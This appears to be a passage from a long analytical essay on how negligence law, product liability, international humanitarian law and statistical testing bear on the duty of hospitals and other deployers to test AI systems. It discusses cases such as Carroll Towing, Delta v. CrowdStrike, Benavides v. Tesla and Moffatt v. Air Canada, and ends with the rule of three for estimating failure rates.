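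In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the answer depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

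The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and crews were constantly moving barges. Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during daylight working hours, so the barge owner had to bear part of the loss.

To illustrate the formula, suppose an attendant costs $30 a day and a sinking would cost $50,000. If the chance of a breakaway is 1 in 5,000 each day, the expected loss is $10 a day, so the owner can reasonably go without an attendant. If heavy traffic raises the chance to 1 in 500, the expected loss is $100 a day, so leaving the barge unattended is negligent.

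This example assumes that the attendant would always save the barge. If the attendant would save it only half the time, the owner should compare the $30 with $50, the expected loss that the attendant would prevent. Similarly, a month of extra testing rarely removes all of an AI system's errors, so a court should compare the cost of the testing with the harm from the errors it would probably have caught.

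Hand put no numbers into his own formula. In another case two years later, he admitted that it applies a quantitative test to things that people can't measure on one scale, and that only the burden can ever be estimated in figures, and often not even that. The formula is most useful when the burden is much larger or smaller than P times L, and close cases depend on somebody's judgment of P and L.

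Herbosch applies the formula to deployers. Relying on an AI system may be acceptable if more training or oversight would cost too much for the improvement it would bring. L also depends on the type of error. With software that reads medical scans, a missed tumour usually does more harm than a false alarm, although too many false alarms can make the software useless. In triage, making a seriously ill patient wait should count for much more than sending a mildly ill one straight to a doctor. A developer's single accuracy figure combines the two types of error, so a hospital can learn little about L from it.

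American courts also use a version of Hand's test without the algebra. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Section 3 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical and emotional harm lists three primary factors for judging reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. These are Hand's three variables, but calling them primary leaves room for others, and the Institute doesn't tell juries to multiply them.

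English courts reach similar results by reasoning from case to case. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a garage worker with one good eye was hammering at a rusty bolt when a chip of metal flew into that eye and blinded him. The council knew about his eyesight but hadn't given him goggles, and argued that it did not normally give them to mechanics doing this work. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, decided by three to two that the council should have given this man goggles, even if it could reasonably leave the others without them. He was no more likely than the other mechanics to be hit by a chip, but the injury would be worse for him because losing one eye would leave him blind.

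The care someone owes can depend on who is exposed to the risk. A hospital that knows its emergency department treats many frail, elderly patients would probably have to check how the triage software performs on them, because wrongly delaying their care by an hour could do them more harm. Good average performance across all patients would be a weak defence if the hospital knew that some could be harmed much more by a mistake.

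### Whether the law requires testing

American courts disagree about whether failing to test is a wrong in itself. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal court in Minnesota treated the duty to test as part of the duties to design a product safely, make it properly and warn of its dangers. The court reasoned that a failure to test cannot hurt anyone if the manufacturer does all three well. Other courts state the duty more directly. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) quotes a ruling that a manufacturer must adequately test its product and design when it decides whether the risks outweigh the benefits.

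The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because a company that skips testing can't use its ignorance as a defence. The *Restatement* volume on product liability treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. If a month of ordinary tests would have shown that a drug damages the liver, a company that skipped those tests and sold the drug without a warning is in the same legal position as one that ran them, saw the damage and still sold it without a warning.

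The leading case is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for more than 30 years and died of the diseases it caused. The manufacturers argued that the danger to insulation workers had not been apparent for much of that time. The federal appeals court held them to the knowledge of experts in their field, which meant following the scientific literature and testing their products. The amount of research had to match the danger, and a manufacturer could not wait for others to discover it. There was evidence that none of the companies had tested how their products affected the workers who used them.

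These rules apply to sellers, and a hospital that buys software to use on its own patients usually isn't one. Its position would be closer to a developer's if its own staff built the software. Still, ordinary negligence law also judges people by what they should have known. Herbosch argues that a deployer who picks an AI system clearly unsuited to its purpose will generally be negligent. If a quick check of old records would have shown that the software misses heart attacks in women, the hospital would struggle to defend itself by saying it didn't know.

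But the rule covers only what *reasonable* testing would reveal. Herbosch observes that at some point further training costs more than it gains. There is also no obvious standard for when a system is good enough. Developers can choose among several measures of accuracy, and one system may do better than another on some kinds of case and worse on others. The performance of the people the software replaces seems a natural benchmark, but organisations often haven't recorded it. In Herbosch's view, using a system that doesn't outperform people isn't necessarily negligent, since it may be cheaper or reach more people.

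### Duties after release

A test done before release cannot reveal a fault that appears only in wider use. American law therefore gives sellers some duties after a sale. Under section 10 of the product liability *Restatement*, a seller should warn customers if a reasonable seller would do so, and that depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows about a substantial danger from the product, or "reasonably should know" about it;
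- the seller can identify the people who need the warning, who probably don't know about the risk;
- the seller can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The "reasonably should know" standard comes close to a duty to monitor, since a seller who ignores complaints may still be liable for the dangers they would have revealed. Monitoring duties are strongest for medicines. Sharkey explains that American drug makers must watch for new side effects and revise their labels as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a serious hazard. Lawsuits add pressure to comply, which matters because regulators have limited staff and know less about the drugs than the companies do. Sharkey wants courts to treat AI the same way, so that a developer who has tested a model before release and documented the tests can't then ignore dangers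 that emerge once people use it.

Sharkey relies partly on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added after the turbines reached customers. The case gives a developer good reason to think about what customers will add to its model. It is weaker support for a continuing duty to monitor, because the Court was applying maritime law and liability depended on what the maker knew or had reason to know about how customers would use the turbines.

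Courts are much more cautious about recalls. Under section 11 of the same *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a specific law requires the recall, or if the seller starts one and carries it out carelessly. Recalls are expensive, and regulators are better placed than juries to judge whether one is worthwhile. This reasoning fits cars better than software. A developer that hosts its own model can often withdraw a faulty version in minutes, at little cost compared with collecting half a million vehicles. A court applying Hand's formula might well expect it to do so.

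A deployer faces the equivalent question of whether to keep using a system. Herbosch treats continued reliance as a decision that can be negligent, just like adoption. If a hospital's records show by June that the triage software it adopted in January often sends patients with sepsis to wait, continuing to use it unchanged would be a failure of care, even if the original tests were adequate.

### An untested update: Delta v. CrowdStrike

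On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed their computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta says CrowdStrike omitted even minimal testing, routine quality assurance and a staged release. Delta also says that CrowdStrike installed the update on Delta's computers without the airline's knowledge or consent.

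On 16 May 2025 a Georgia state judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed most of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike to go ahead, including one for gross negligence, which in Georgia means a lack of even slight care (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). According to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, the judge cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The judge also noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong".

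Delta's allegation is damaging because it supports both breach and causation. The precaution would have cost almost nothing, and Delta says it would certainly have exposed the fault. Most claimants who complain of too little testing can't make the same claim about causation, because the error that hurt them was rare and a longer test might have missed it too.

The judge has not found CrowdStrike negligent. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In mid-2026 CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its financial reports, still described the exchange of evidence as ongoing. Even if Delta wins, its contract and Georgia law cap the damages.

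CrowdStrike and Microsoft, whose operating system the affected computers ran, say that Delta took so long to recover because its systems were outdated and it refused help. A trial could therefore examine the deployer's duty of care as well as the developer's. Delta could not test an update it didn't know was coming, but it could prepare for computer failures.

### Use on the wrong roads: Benavides v. Tesla

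On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV whose occupants were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled. The claim against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami as a product liability claim for defective design and inadequate warnings, not as an ordinary negligence claim. The claimants argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways yet let drivers switch it on anywhere, and that its publicity led drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed the distracted driver. In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243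 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jurors believed Autopilot's design and rollout contributed to drivers' inattention. Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla had also complained that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, arguing that such large awards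 discourage useful innovation (ifeng, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026, in Chinese). If the court applied that limit to the figures above, Tesla would still owe about $170 million.

The missing care here was partly a technical restriction on where the feature could be used. A car that can detect its location can block a feature in places where its designers never meant drivers to use it. The jurors put most of the blame on McGee, who was using the system. An organisation that lets its staff use an AI system outside the conditions it was designed for is in something like McGee's position, and tests done under the intended conditions will not help it much.

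### An inaccurate chatbot: Moffatt v. Air Canada

The smallest of the three claims is closest to an ordinary deployer's situation. In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

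In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for false information its website chatbot gave a customer. The ruling was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It said it would comply, and the case is over.

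The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, but it didn't say what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. A deployer with test records could at least have argued that its testing was enough. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a claimant can win without knowing how a system works if the deployer doesn't explain how it checked the system.

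Herbosch cites the case as an example of a duty to ensure that a chatbot does not misinform its users. The customer won compensation under negligence law for a purely financial loss, because Air Canada, as a service provider, owed the customer a duty to give accurate information.

### When nobody could have predicted the error

These three cases involved errors that a competent tester could have looked for. Selbst worries about errors that nobody can anticipate. Many AI tools advise a professional rather than act by themselves, and they are useful because they find patterns that people can't. A doctor who sees an odd recommendation may therefore be unable to tell whether it is a mistake or an insight. Negligence law makes people pay only for harm they could have avoided with more care. Selbst argues that if unforeseeable errors become normal, negligence law stops working. AI could reduce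 total injuries while leaving the people it does injure unable to sue successfully.

Selbst identifies three further problems. People have limited attention and can't supervise a machine well for long. Software adds security weaknesses to decisions that never used to depend on it. And AI's errors can fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Courts normally adapt to a new technology as they learn what careful use looks like, but Selbst doubts that this will happen quickly enough with AI, because developers keep their systems secret, careful use varies with the setting, and the technology changes quickly. The pace of the Key Largo litigation gives this doubt some support, since the appeal was still pending seven years after the 2019 crash.

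Herbosch replies that the law only requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact accident. A hospital can't predict which patients its triage software will misjudge, but it knows that the software will misjudge some and that they may get worse while they wait. Relying on the software is therefore like taking any other known risk, and a court can ask whether that risk was reasonable. When nobody can usefully check the individual outputs, the court should look harder at the decision to use the system at all.

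Herbosch seems to have the better argument on pre-deployment testing. An individual error may be unpredictable, but a hospital can estimate how often errors happen and which patients they affect by comparing the software's advice with the outcomes in its own records. It can then decide whether the error rate is acceptable before anyone relies on the software. Selbst's argument is stronger on compensation for patients who are still injured. If a hospital tested sensibly and chose a good system, a patient harmed by one of the remaining errors will usually get no compensation. Herbosch accepts this because the law already treats patients the same way when a careful doctor's treatment fails. Selbst thinks negligence law should compensate people for their injuries, and so regards this as a serious failure.

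Herbosch's reply also depends on AI being limited to specific tasks, so that its likely harms are easy to list. He concedes that more general systems may weaken his argument. General-purpose models now write software, do research and carry out long plans. A hospital can easily foresee that a triage tool will underrate an illness, but it will find it much harder to list what an assistant with access to its whole computer system might do.

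In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main form of liability for companies that build general-purpose models, because it is flexible enough to cover the models' many uses and takes account of benefits to people outside the company. But he wants courts to change it in two ways. Developers should owe a duty for economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A claimant should also be able to reach a jury without separate proof of carelessness if a model does something like a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. Product liability law already has a similar rule for products that malfunction.

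### Relying on the developer's tests

Many deployers will have done little testing of their own and will point to the developer's results. On Selbst's account, that may be enough to defeat a claim, because the user could not have foreseen the error. Selbst doesn't want this outcome. He focuses on users partly because he thinks a professional shouldn't be able to escape a duty of care by buying a more advanced computer and leaving the manufacturer to pay. He proposes legislation that would at least require AI to be interpretable and transparent, which would give users a better chance of spotting errors. The American model-card rule, which ends on 28 December 2026, was a modest step in that direction for health software.

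Under Herbosch's approach, the developer's tests are evidence about whether the hospital made a reasonable choice. The tests would help the hospital if they covered similar patients and the same task, and if the hospital also supervised the software in use. They would help much less if the developer had tested only younger patients, or if a brief local check would have shown a problem. Herbosch also expects more of the deployer where the system can't explain its outputs and staff can't check them independently. He adds that a deployer who knowingly takes the risk can't recover from the developer. A hospital that did so and paid an injured patient could therefore bear the whole loss. Under Sharkey's account of product liability, by contrast, developers may remain liable for a defective component inside someone else's product.

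Herbosch doesn't think more supervision is always better, because people who watch a reliable system all day lose concentration and those who see too many warnings start to ignore them. He would relax the standard slightly for staff who do this kind of routine checking. He also argues that where AI clearly outperforms people, failing to use it could be negligent. This argument would count against a hospital that kept a good triage system in silent running for years while patients waited longer than necessary.

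Ramakrishnan writes about developers, so the implications for deployers have to be inferred. The malfunction rule would make it easier for an injured patient to sue the company that built the model, and the hospital might then face fewer claims. But he also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because whatever they find can become evidence against them. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before release. Until that happens, a deployer should be wary of a test report that shows no problems, since the developer had a legal incentive not to look for any.

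Deployers, like sellers, have an incentive not to test. If a hospital records its software's errors, an injured patient's lawyer can ask for those records. The rule that treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed removes much of the advantage of not testing. If courts apply the same rule to deployers, a hospital that avoids testing will gain little legal protection and will know less about the software it uses on its patients.

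## Legal theory: where the two standards agree and where they differ

The "feasible" and "reasonable" standards both require someone to judge afterwards whether a person took enough care, given the resources and knowledge they had. Neither sets a numerical threshold or demands perfect safety. The two standards differ in which reasons can excuse taking less care, and in what happens to someone who took too little.

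### Reasons for taking less care

In tort law, the usual reason for omitting a precaution is its burden, including any benefit people lose when it makes an activity slower or less useful. In war, the reasons are military, such as danger to troops.

IHL also permits attackers to cause civilian deaths they expect, as long as the deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, describes this rule as essentially endorsing a limited amount of unintended civilian death. Surgeons and carmakers also know that some patients and drivers will die. But most patients and drivers benefit from taking the risk, while civilians near a target usually gain nothing from the attack.

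### Resources and knowledge

The law of armed conflict requires an army to use the means available to it, so a force with surveillance drones must check more than a force without them. Negligence law makes less allowance for a lack of money. A court considers what a precaution costs, but it generally asks what a reasonable hospital would have done, not what this hospital could afford after a bad year. A small clinic that uses a triage tool it cannot afford to check is in a weak position, because it could have carried on without the tool. Doing what most people do may not be enough either. As Rane (2024) explains in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person doesn't.

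Both laws judge people on what they knew or should have known at the time. In the UK Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), this affected when employers could be liable for damage to workers' hearing. Mrs Baker had lost some of her hearing after years of working in factory noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code had recommended a limit of 90. Three of the five judges held that an average employer could rely on that code until the late 1980s, and allowed two more years for employers to act, so Mrs Baker lost her case. Two other employers were potentially liable from 1985, five years before the rest, because they had understood by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing.

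O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, objects that the decision treats an employer who investigates risks more harshly than one who does nothing. A deployer could likewise conclude that testing its AI would increase its liability. IHL avoids part of this problem, at least on paper, because Article 57 makes checking a duty in its own right, so a commander can be in breach just for failing to check. Under negligence law, a deployer's ignorance counts against it only if a reasonable deployer would have found out.

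### What happens after a breach

Tort law makes the wrongdoer pay the injured person, while IHL holds individuals responsible through criminal law and states responsible through reparation. War crimes require wilful conduct, which usually means acting intentionally or recklessly, so an officer who carelessly approves a badly tested system has not committed one.

Crootof doesn't want to make carelessness a war crime. Fatal accidents are common in war, so that would make nearly every commander a war criminal, and prosecutors would either bring no cases or bring them for political reasons. Crootof cites the legal scholar John Coffee, who wrote that tort law prices behaviour while criminal law prohibits it. Armies are allowed to do dangerous things, so Crootof thinks tort law is better suited to regulating them.

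A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, but its victims usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim. On 3 July 1988 Aegis, the computerised combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes*, mislabelled an Iranian airliner as an F-14 fighter. Other data suggested that the plane was no threat, but the crew authorised the system to fire, and all 290 people on board died. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but it never admitted fault.

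Most civilians harmed in war get much less compensation than injured patients do. In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Hathaway and Squires (2026) point out that states owe no compensation for harm from lawful acts, and that civilians often go unpaid even when the act was unlawful. This difference also affects who can get evidence about testing. A family that lost someone in an air strike usually has no way to obtain the army's test records, whereas an injured patient's lawyer can ask for the hospital's.

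### Three tests, from lenient to strict

Courts have developed several tests for when a precaution costs too much to be required. The most lenient is cost-justified precaution, which is how economists read Hand's formula. It lets an organisation skip any precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents.

The gross disproportion standard requires more precaution. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English case about a mine owner's duty to keep the roof and sides of underground roads secure. According to CASCAIDr's note on the case (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that securing them was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner had to compare the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and had a defence only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant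 beside the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice is somewhat greater than the risk it averts.

Old Square Chambers, a group of British barristers, calls this the classic statement of the test, but O'Leary reports that the judges in Mrs Baker's case disagreed about whether the disproportion must be gross. The majority thought it need not be. On their view the test comes close to ordinary negligence, except that the employer has to prove its defence. O'Leary doubts that this shift in the burden of proof will matter much in practice. It could matter for AI, though, because a deployer that never estimated its system's error rate would have little evidence for its defence.

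The strictest of the three tests comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981). Cotton dust causes brown lung, a disease that can permanently damage breathing. A statute told the workplace safety agency, OSHA, to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". Textile companies argued that OSHA had to show that the costs of its dust limits were reasonable relative to their benefits. The Court rejected this argument. It took "feasible" in its dictionary sense, "capable of being done", and concluded that Congress had already put workers' health above every other consideration, except where protecting it was unachievable. If a cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre and a feasibility analysis supported 500, OSHA had to choose 500.

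Feasible limits can still leave a lot of harm. OSHA expected 13% of yarn workers to have at least the mildest grade of byssinosis under its new limit of 200 micrograms, compared with 25% under the industry's proposal of 500. The textile workers' union wanted 100, but OSHA thought that was beyond the industry's technical capabilities.

The invented figures below show how the two standards differ. A hospital is considering three more tests of its triage software. Each would prevent $100,000 of expected harm that the others would miss, and the cost of each includes any harm from delay.

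| Further test | Cost | Cost-justified precaution | Gross disproportion | Capable of being done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check against old records | $40,000 | Must do | Must do | Must do |
| A month of silent running | $150,000 | May skip | Must do | Must do |
| A large trial | $2 million | May skip | May skip | Must do, if achievable |

Asquith did not say how far a precaution's cost must exceed its benefit to be grossly disproportionate, though 1.5 times is presumably too little and 20 times is presumably enough.

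Lawyers disagreed about the word "feasible" in American workplace safety law much as they disagree about it in Article 57. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears appeals against OSHA's citations, had long held that "feasible" required weighing costs against benefits. After the Supreme Court's ruling, OSHRC's *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) acknowledged that the word rules out such weighing in the provision on toxic materials. That doesn't settle what the treaty means, because the definition states use in the law of war mentions military considerations and the American provision contained nothing comparable.

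The American cases help with a difficulty in the strict reading of Article 57, which is that an army can always test for another week. Under American law, OSHA can act only against a significant risk. The Court also suggested that if one respirator protected a worker as well as five, OSHA might be able to require only one. A deployer held to a similar test could stop when the remaining risk was insignificant, or when further testing would reveal nothing useful.

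### Keating's case for spending more

By definition, each dollar spent beyond the cost-justified point prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, defends spending more anyway when the danger is death or devastating injury. He ranks cost-justified precaution as the most lenient standard and feasible precaution as stricter. A "safe" standard is the strictest and requires removing every significant risk whatever the cost. American law applies the "safe" standard to pesticide residues on food, for example.

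Keating starts from the fact that money can't repair some injuries. A company that damages someone's car can be fair to them afterwards by paying for the repair, but it can't do that for someone it kills, so it has to be fair to people when it exposes them to the risk of death.

He then asks what could justify that exposure. Suppose equipment has fallen on a television technician during a broadcast of *Baywatch* to a billion people, and the only way to save the technician is to interrupt the show for 30 minutes. A cost-benefit analysis would compare the total amount viewers would pay to keep watching with the value of one life, so with enough viewers it would favor letting the technician die. Keating rejects adding up the viewers' losses because each viewer would lose only an evening's entertainment, and no number of such losses is comparable to a death. If the choice were between death for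 some people and quadriplegia for others, the harms would be comparable and the numbers would matter.

On this view, it is fair to expose people to a significant risk of devastating injury only if removing the risk would impose a comparable burden on someone. Keating accepts that shutting down an important industry can be such a burden, because people need work and goods. He uses this to justify the feasibility test, which requires an industry to reduce a risk as far as it can without endangering its survival, even if some firms fail. The test can also require more than anyone currently achieves. One American court upheld a limit on coke-oven emissions that the cleanest modern oven met only a third of the time.

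Keating is uneasy that one part of the test treats an industry's market success as proof that it is worth the danger. Black miners in apartheid South Africa may have been better off taking dangerous jobs than refusing them, but that didn't make the terms fair. Similarly, strong sales of a triage product don't show that patients should bear its risks.

Keating's argument applies differently to different deployers. A bank whose software wrongly charges a customer can usually repay the money, and Keating accepts cost-justified precaution where compensation can fully repair the harm. A wrongful decision that makes someone lose their home is harder to put right. In a hospital the harm can be irreparable, so his argument calls for more testing than Hand's formula does. If the testing costs only money, the hospital resembles the broadcaster, but if it delays a system that would save other patients,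 testing also leads to deaths, and by Keating's reasoning the number of deaths on each side matters.

### The economists' reply

Economists answer that the extra money would do more good elsewhere. Keating quotes Guido Calabresi, a leading tort scholar, who worried about spending millions to rescue a few identified people when spending the same money on general safety would protect many more. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that people end up worse off overall whenever fairness leads to a different rule from the one that maximises welfare. The textile companies made a version of this argument in *Donovan*. The Court thought the argument had more to do with which hazards OSHA should tackle first than with how strictly OSHA should regulate cotton dust.

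Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a related criticism of the idea that regulators should act against possible harms before they have proof. He argues that the idea offers no guidance because there are risks on every side. For example, a hospital that refuses to use AI is also taking a risk with its patients.

Keating replies that there is almost always a more efficient way to save lives than helping the person in danger now, so a strict economist would never help that person. He also cites a statistician who calculated that being unmarried shortens a man's life by 3,500 days and smoking by 2,250, and who suggested that a rational government would set up dating services. These examples show that the economists' principle can lead to strange conclusions, but not that the lives lost elsewhere are imaginary. Keating was still answering critics in 2019, in *Between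 absolutism and efficiency*.

The economists' reply is stronger when applied to a public hospital than to a company, provided the hospital spends its savings on care. A textile company that avoids buying ventilation equipment can pay the savings to its shareholders, in which case the money may save no lives elsewhere. A hospital with a fixed budget is more likely to spend its savings on patients, and a nurse who spends a month checking software is away from the ward for that month.

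### From the battlefield to the hospital

People who want civilian deployers to do more can also appeal to the law of war. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, even under fire and against an enemy trying to deceive them. A hospital or a bank has more time and is not under fire. On this argument, if the law can require checks from people who find them difficult and dangerous, it should require at least as much from people who find them easy.

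A hospital can adopt IHL's duty to verify without its permission to cause incidental harm, since these are separate rules and the permission depends on military advantage. This addresses the objection that IHL is a poor model for protecting patients because it tolerates foreseen civilian deaths. A hospital that adopted the whole of Article 57 could argue that a few deaths were not excessive given the time the software saved. The argument is only that hospitals should do *at least* as much as armies, and ordinary medical law can require more.

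The objection that "feasible" yields to military need is harder to answer. On Wolf's reading, a commander may omit a check if its military burden outweighs the protection it gives civilians. If a hospital's costs replace the military burden, the test looks very like Hand's formula. Supporters can reply that the same rule should require more of a hospital, because its reasons for skipping a check are usually weaker than a commander's. Delay may lose an army soldiers but a hospital only money. That reply works for a tool that only cuts administrative costs, but much less well for an overcrowded emergency department, where patients may die while the hospital tests the software meant to shorten their wait.

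The two standards also differ in what happens when people are unsure. An attacker can often hold fire, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An emergency department must decide which patient a doctor sees first, and without the software it relies on nurses, who also make mistakes.

Armies test software before combat, often in peacetime, and can take about as much time over it as a hospital can. The comparison with soldiers in battle is therefore better evidence about checking individual outputs than about how long testing should last. It supports a rule that a nurse should look at a patient before accepting the software's advice that the patient can wait. It also supports strict duties for hospitals more than for banks, because a hospital's mistakes, like a mistaken attack, can kill people, while most of a bank's mistakes can be reversed.

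### Payment without fault

Even a deployer that meets the strictest of these tests can miss a failure. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human direction, will inevitably cause such accidents because nobody can fully predict what they will do. Proving that someone was careless, and that the carelessness caused the accident, will be nearly impossible. Crootof therefore proposes making states strictly liable for the weapons' actions, meaning that states would pay without any proof of carelessness. A state could defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

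The model is the law on inherently dangerous but lawful activities, where a risk of serious harm remains even if people take the greatest care. Under negligence law, an organisation that takes reasonable care escapes liability, even if it had no good reason to engage in the activity. Under strict liability it pays for every accident, so it has a reason to consider how often it uses the weapon as well as how carefully. Crootof thinks states might accept this if paying didn't imply a crime. Many already make voluntary payments. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, the United States paid about $32 million to civilians injured in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to the families of those killed.

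The 2016 proposal covers serious violations of IHL, which Crootof calls "war torts". In a second article called *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) objects that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof 2023) discusses the standards of liability and causation, the defences and the remedies for a system that would cover all civilian harm in armed conflict.

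Under this approach, a state that tested a weapon for years and missed a rare fault would owe the victims as much as a state that barely tested it. Testing would still reduce how often a state had to pay, so a state concerned only with money would keep testing until another test cost more than the compensation it was likely to save. This is Hand's formula with the state's expected payments in place of the harm.

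The two standards are equal only if the payments match the harm. The settlement for the Iranian airliner came to about $213,000 for each person killed, and a state that expects to pay sums like that has little financial reason to do expensive tests. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* identifies a similar weakness in tort law, which doesn't try to price what a life was worth to the person who lost it, and concludes that governments also need to regulate such risks directly. Strict liability can compensate victims whom careful testing failed to protect, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to test.

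Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?*, warns that paying for incidental harm regardless of fault is likely to upset the existing balance of interests in the law of war. If lawful and unlawful attacks cost a state the same, it may have less financial reason to avoid unlawful ones. Crootof's separate system of criminal liability would still punish wilful crimes, but not carelessness.

Strict liability would also help the patients Selbst worries about, who are injured by errors that no reasonable test would have found. But unlike a weapon, a triage system may reduce the total number of injuries. If a hospital pays for all of the software's errors but only for its nurses' careless ones, it could save money by keeping the nurses even if the software would harm fewer patients.

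## Statistics: what a test can show and how much testing each standard asks for

A hospital can estimate the cost of another month of testing fairly easily. To apply any of the three legal standards, it also has to estimate what that month would reveal, which takes some statistics. The most useful result, also one of the simplest, applies to a test in which nothing goes wrong.

### The rule of three

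Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p. Suppose also that the cases are independent, so a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on the next. The system then gets through n cases without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails often will seldom manage a long clean run, so a clean run counts against high values of p. To see how high a value it rules out, the tester finds the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

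(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a hospital that tests its software on 300 past cases and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out an error that affects one patient in 10,000, at the same confidence, takes 30,000 cases without a failure, which is a year and a half of patients for a department that sees 20,000 a year.

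The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test of n cases without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the system is safe, but that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before testing. Failures during the test raise the limit, to about 4.7/n after one failure in n cases and about 6.3/n after two.

### 275 million miles

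In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one case, p is 1.09 in 100 million, and a car maker that wants 95% confidence that its cars kill no more people per mile needs about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

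That is the best case, and a single death along the way would raise the distance to roughly 435 million miles. If the car maker wants to estimate the death rate to within 20%, it has to drive until about 96 deaths have occurred, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years. Lower standards of proof help a little. Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Measuring something more common than death helps much more. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough.

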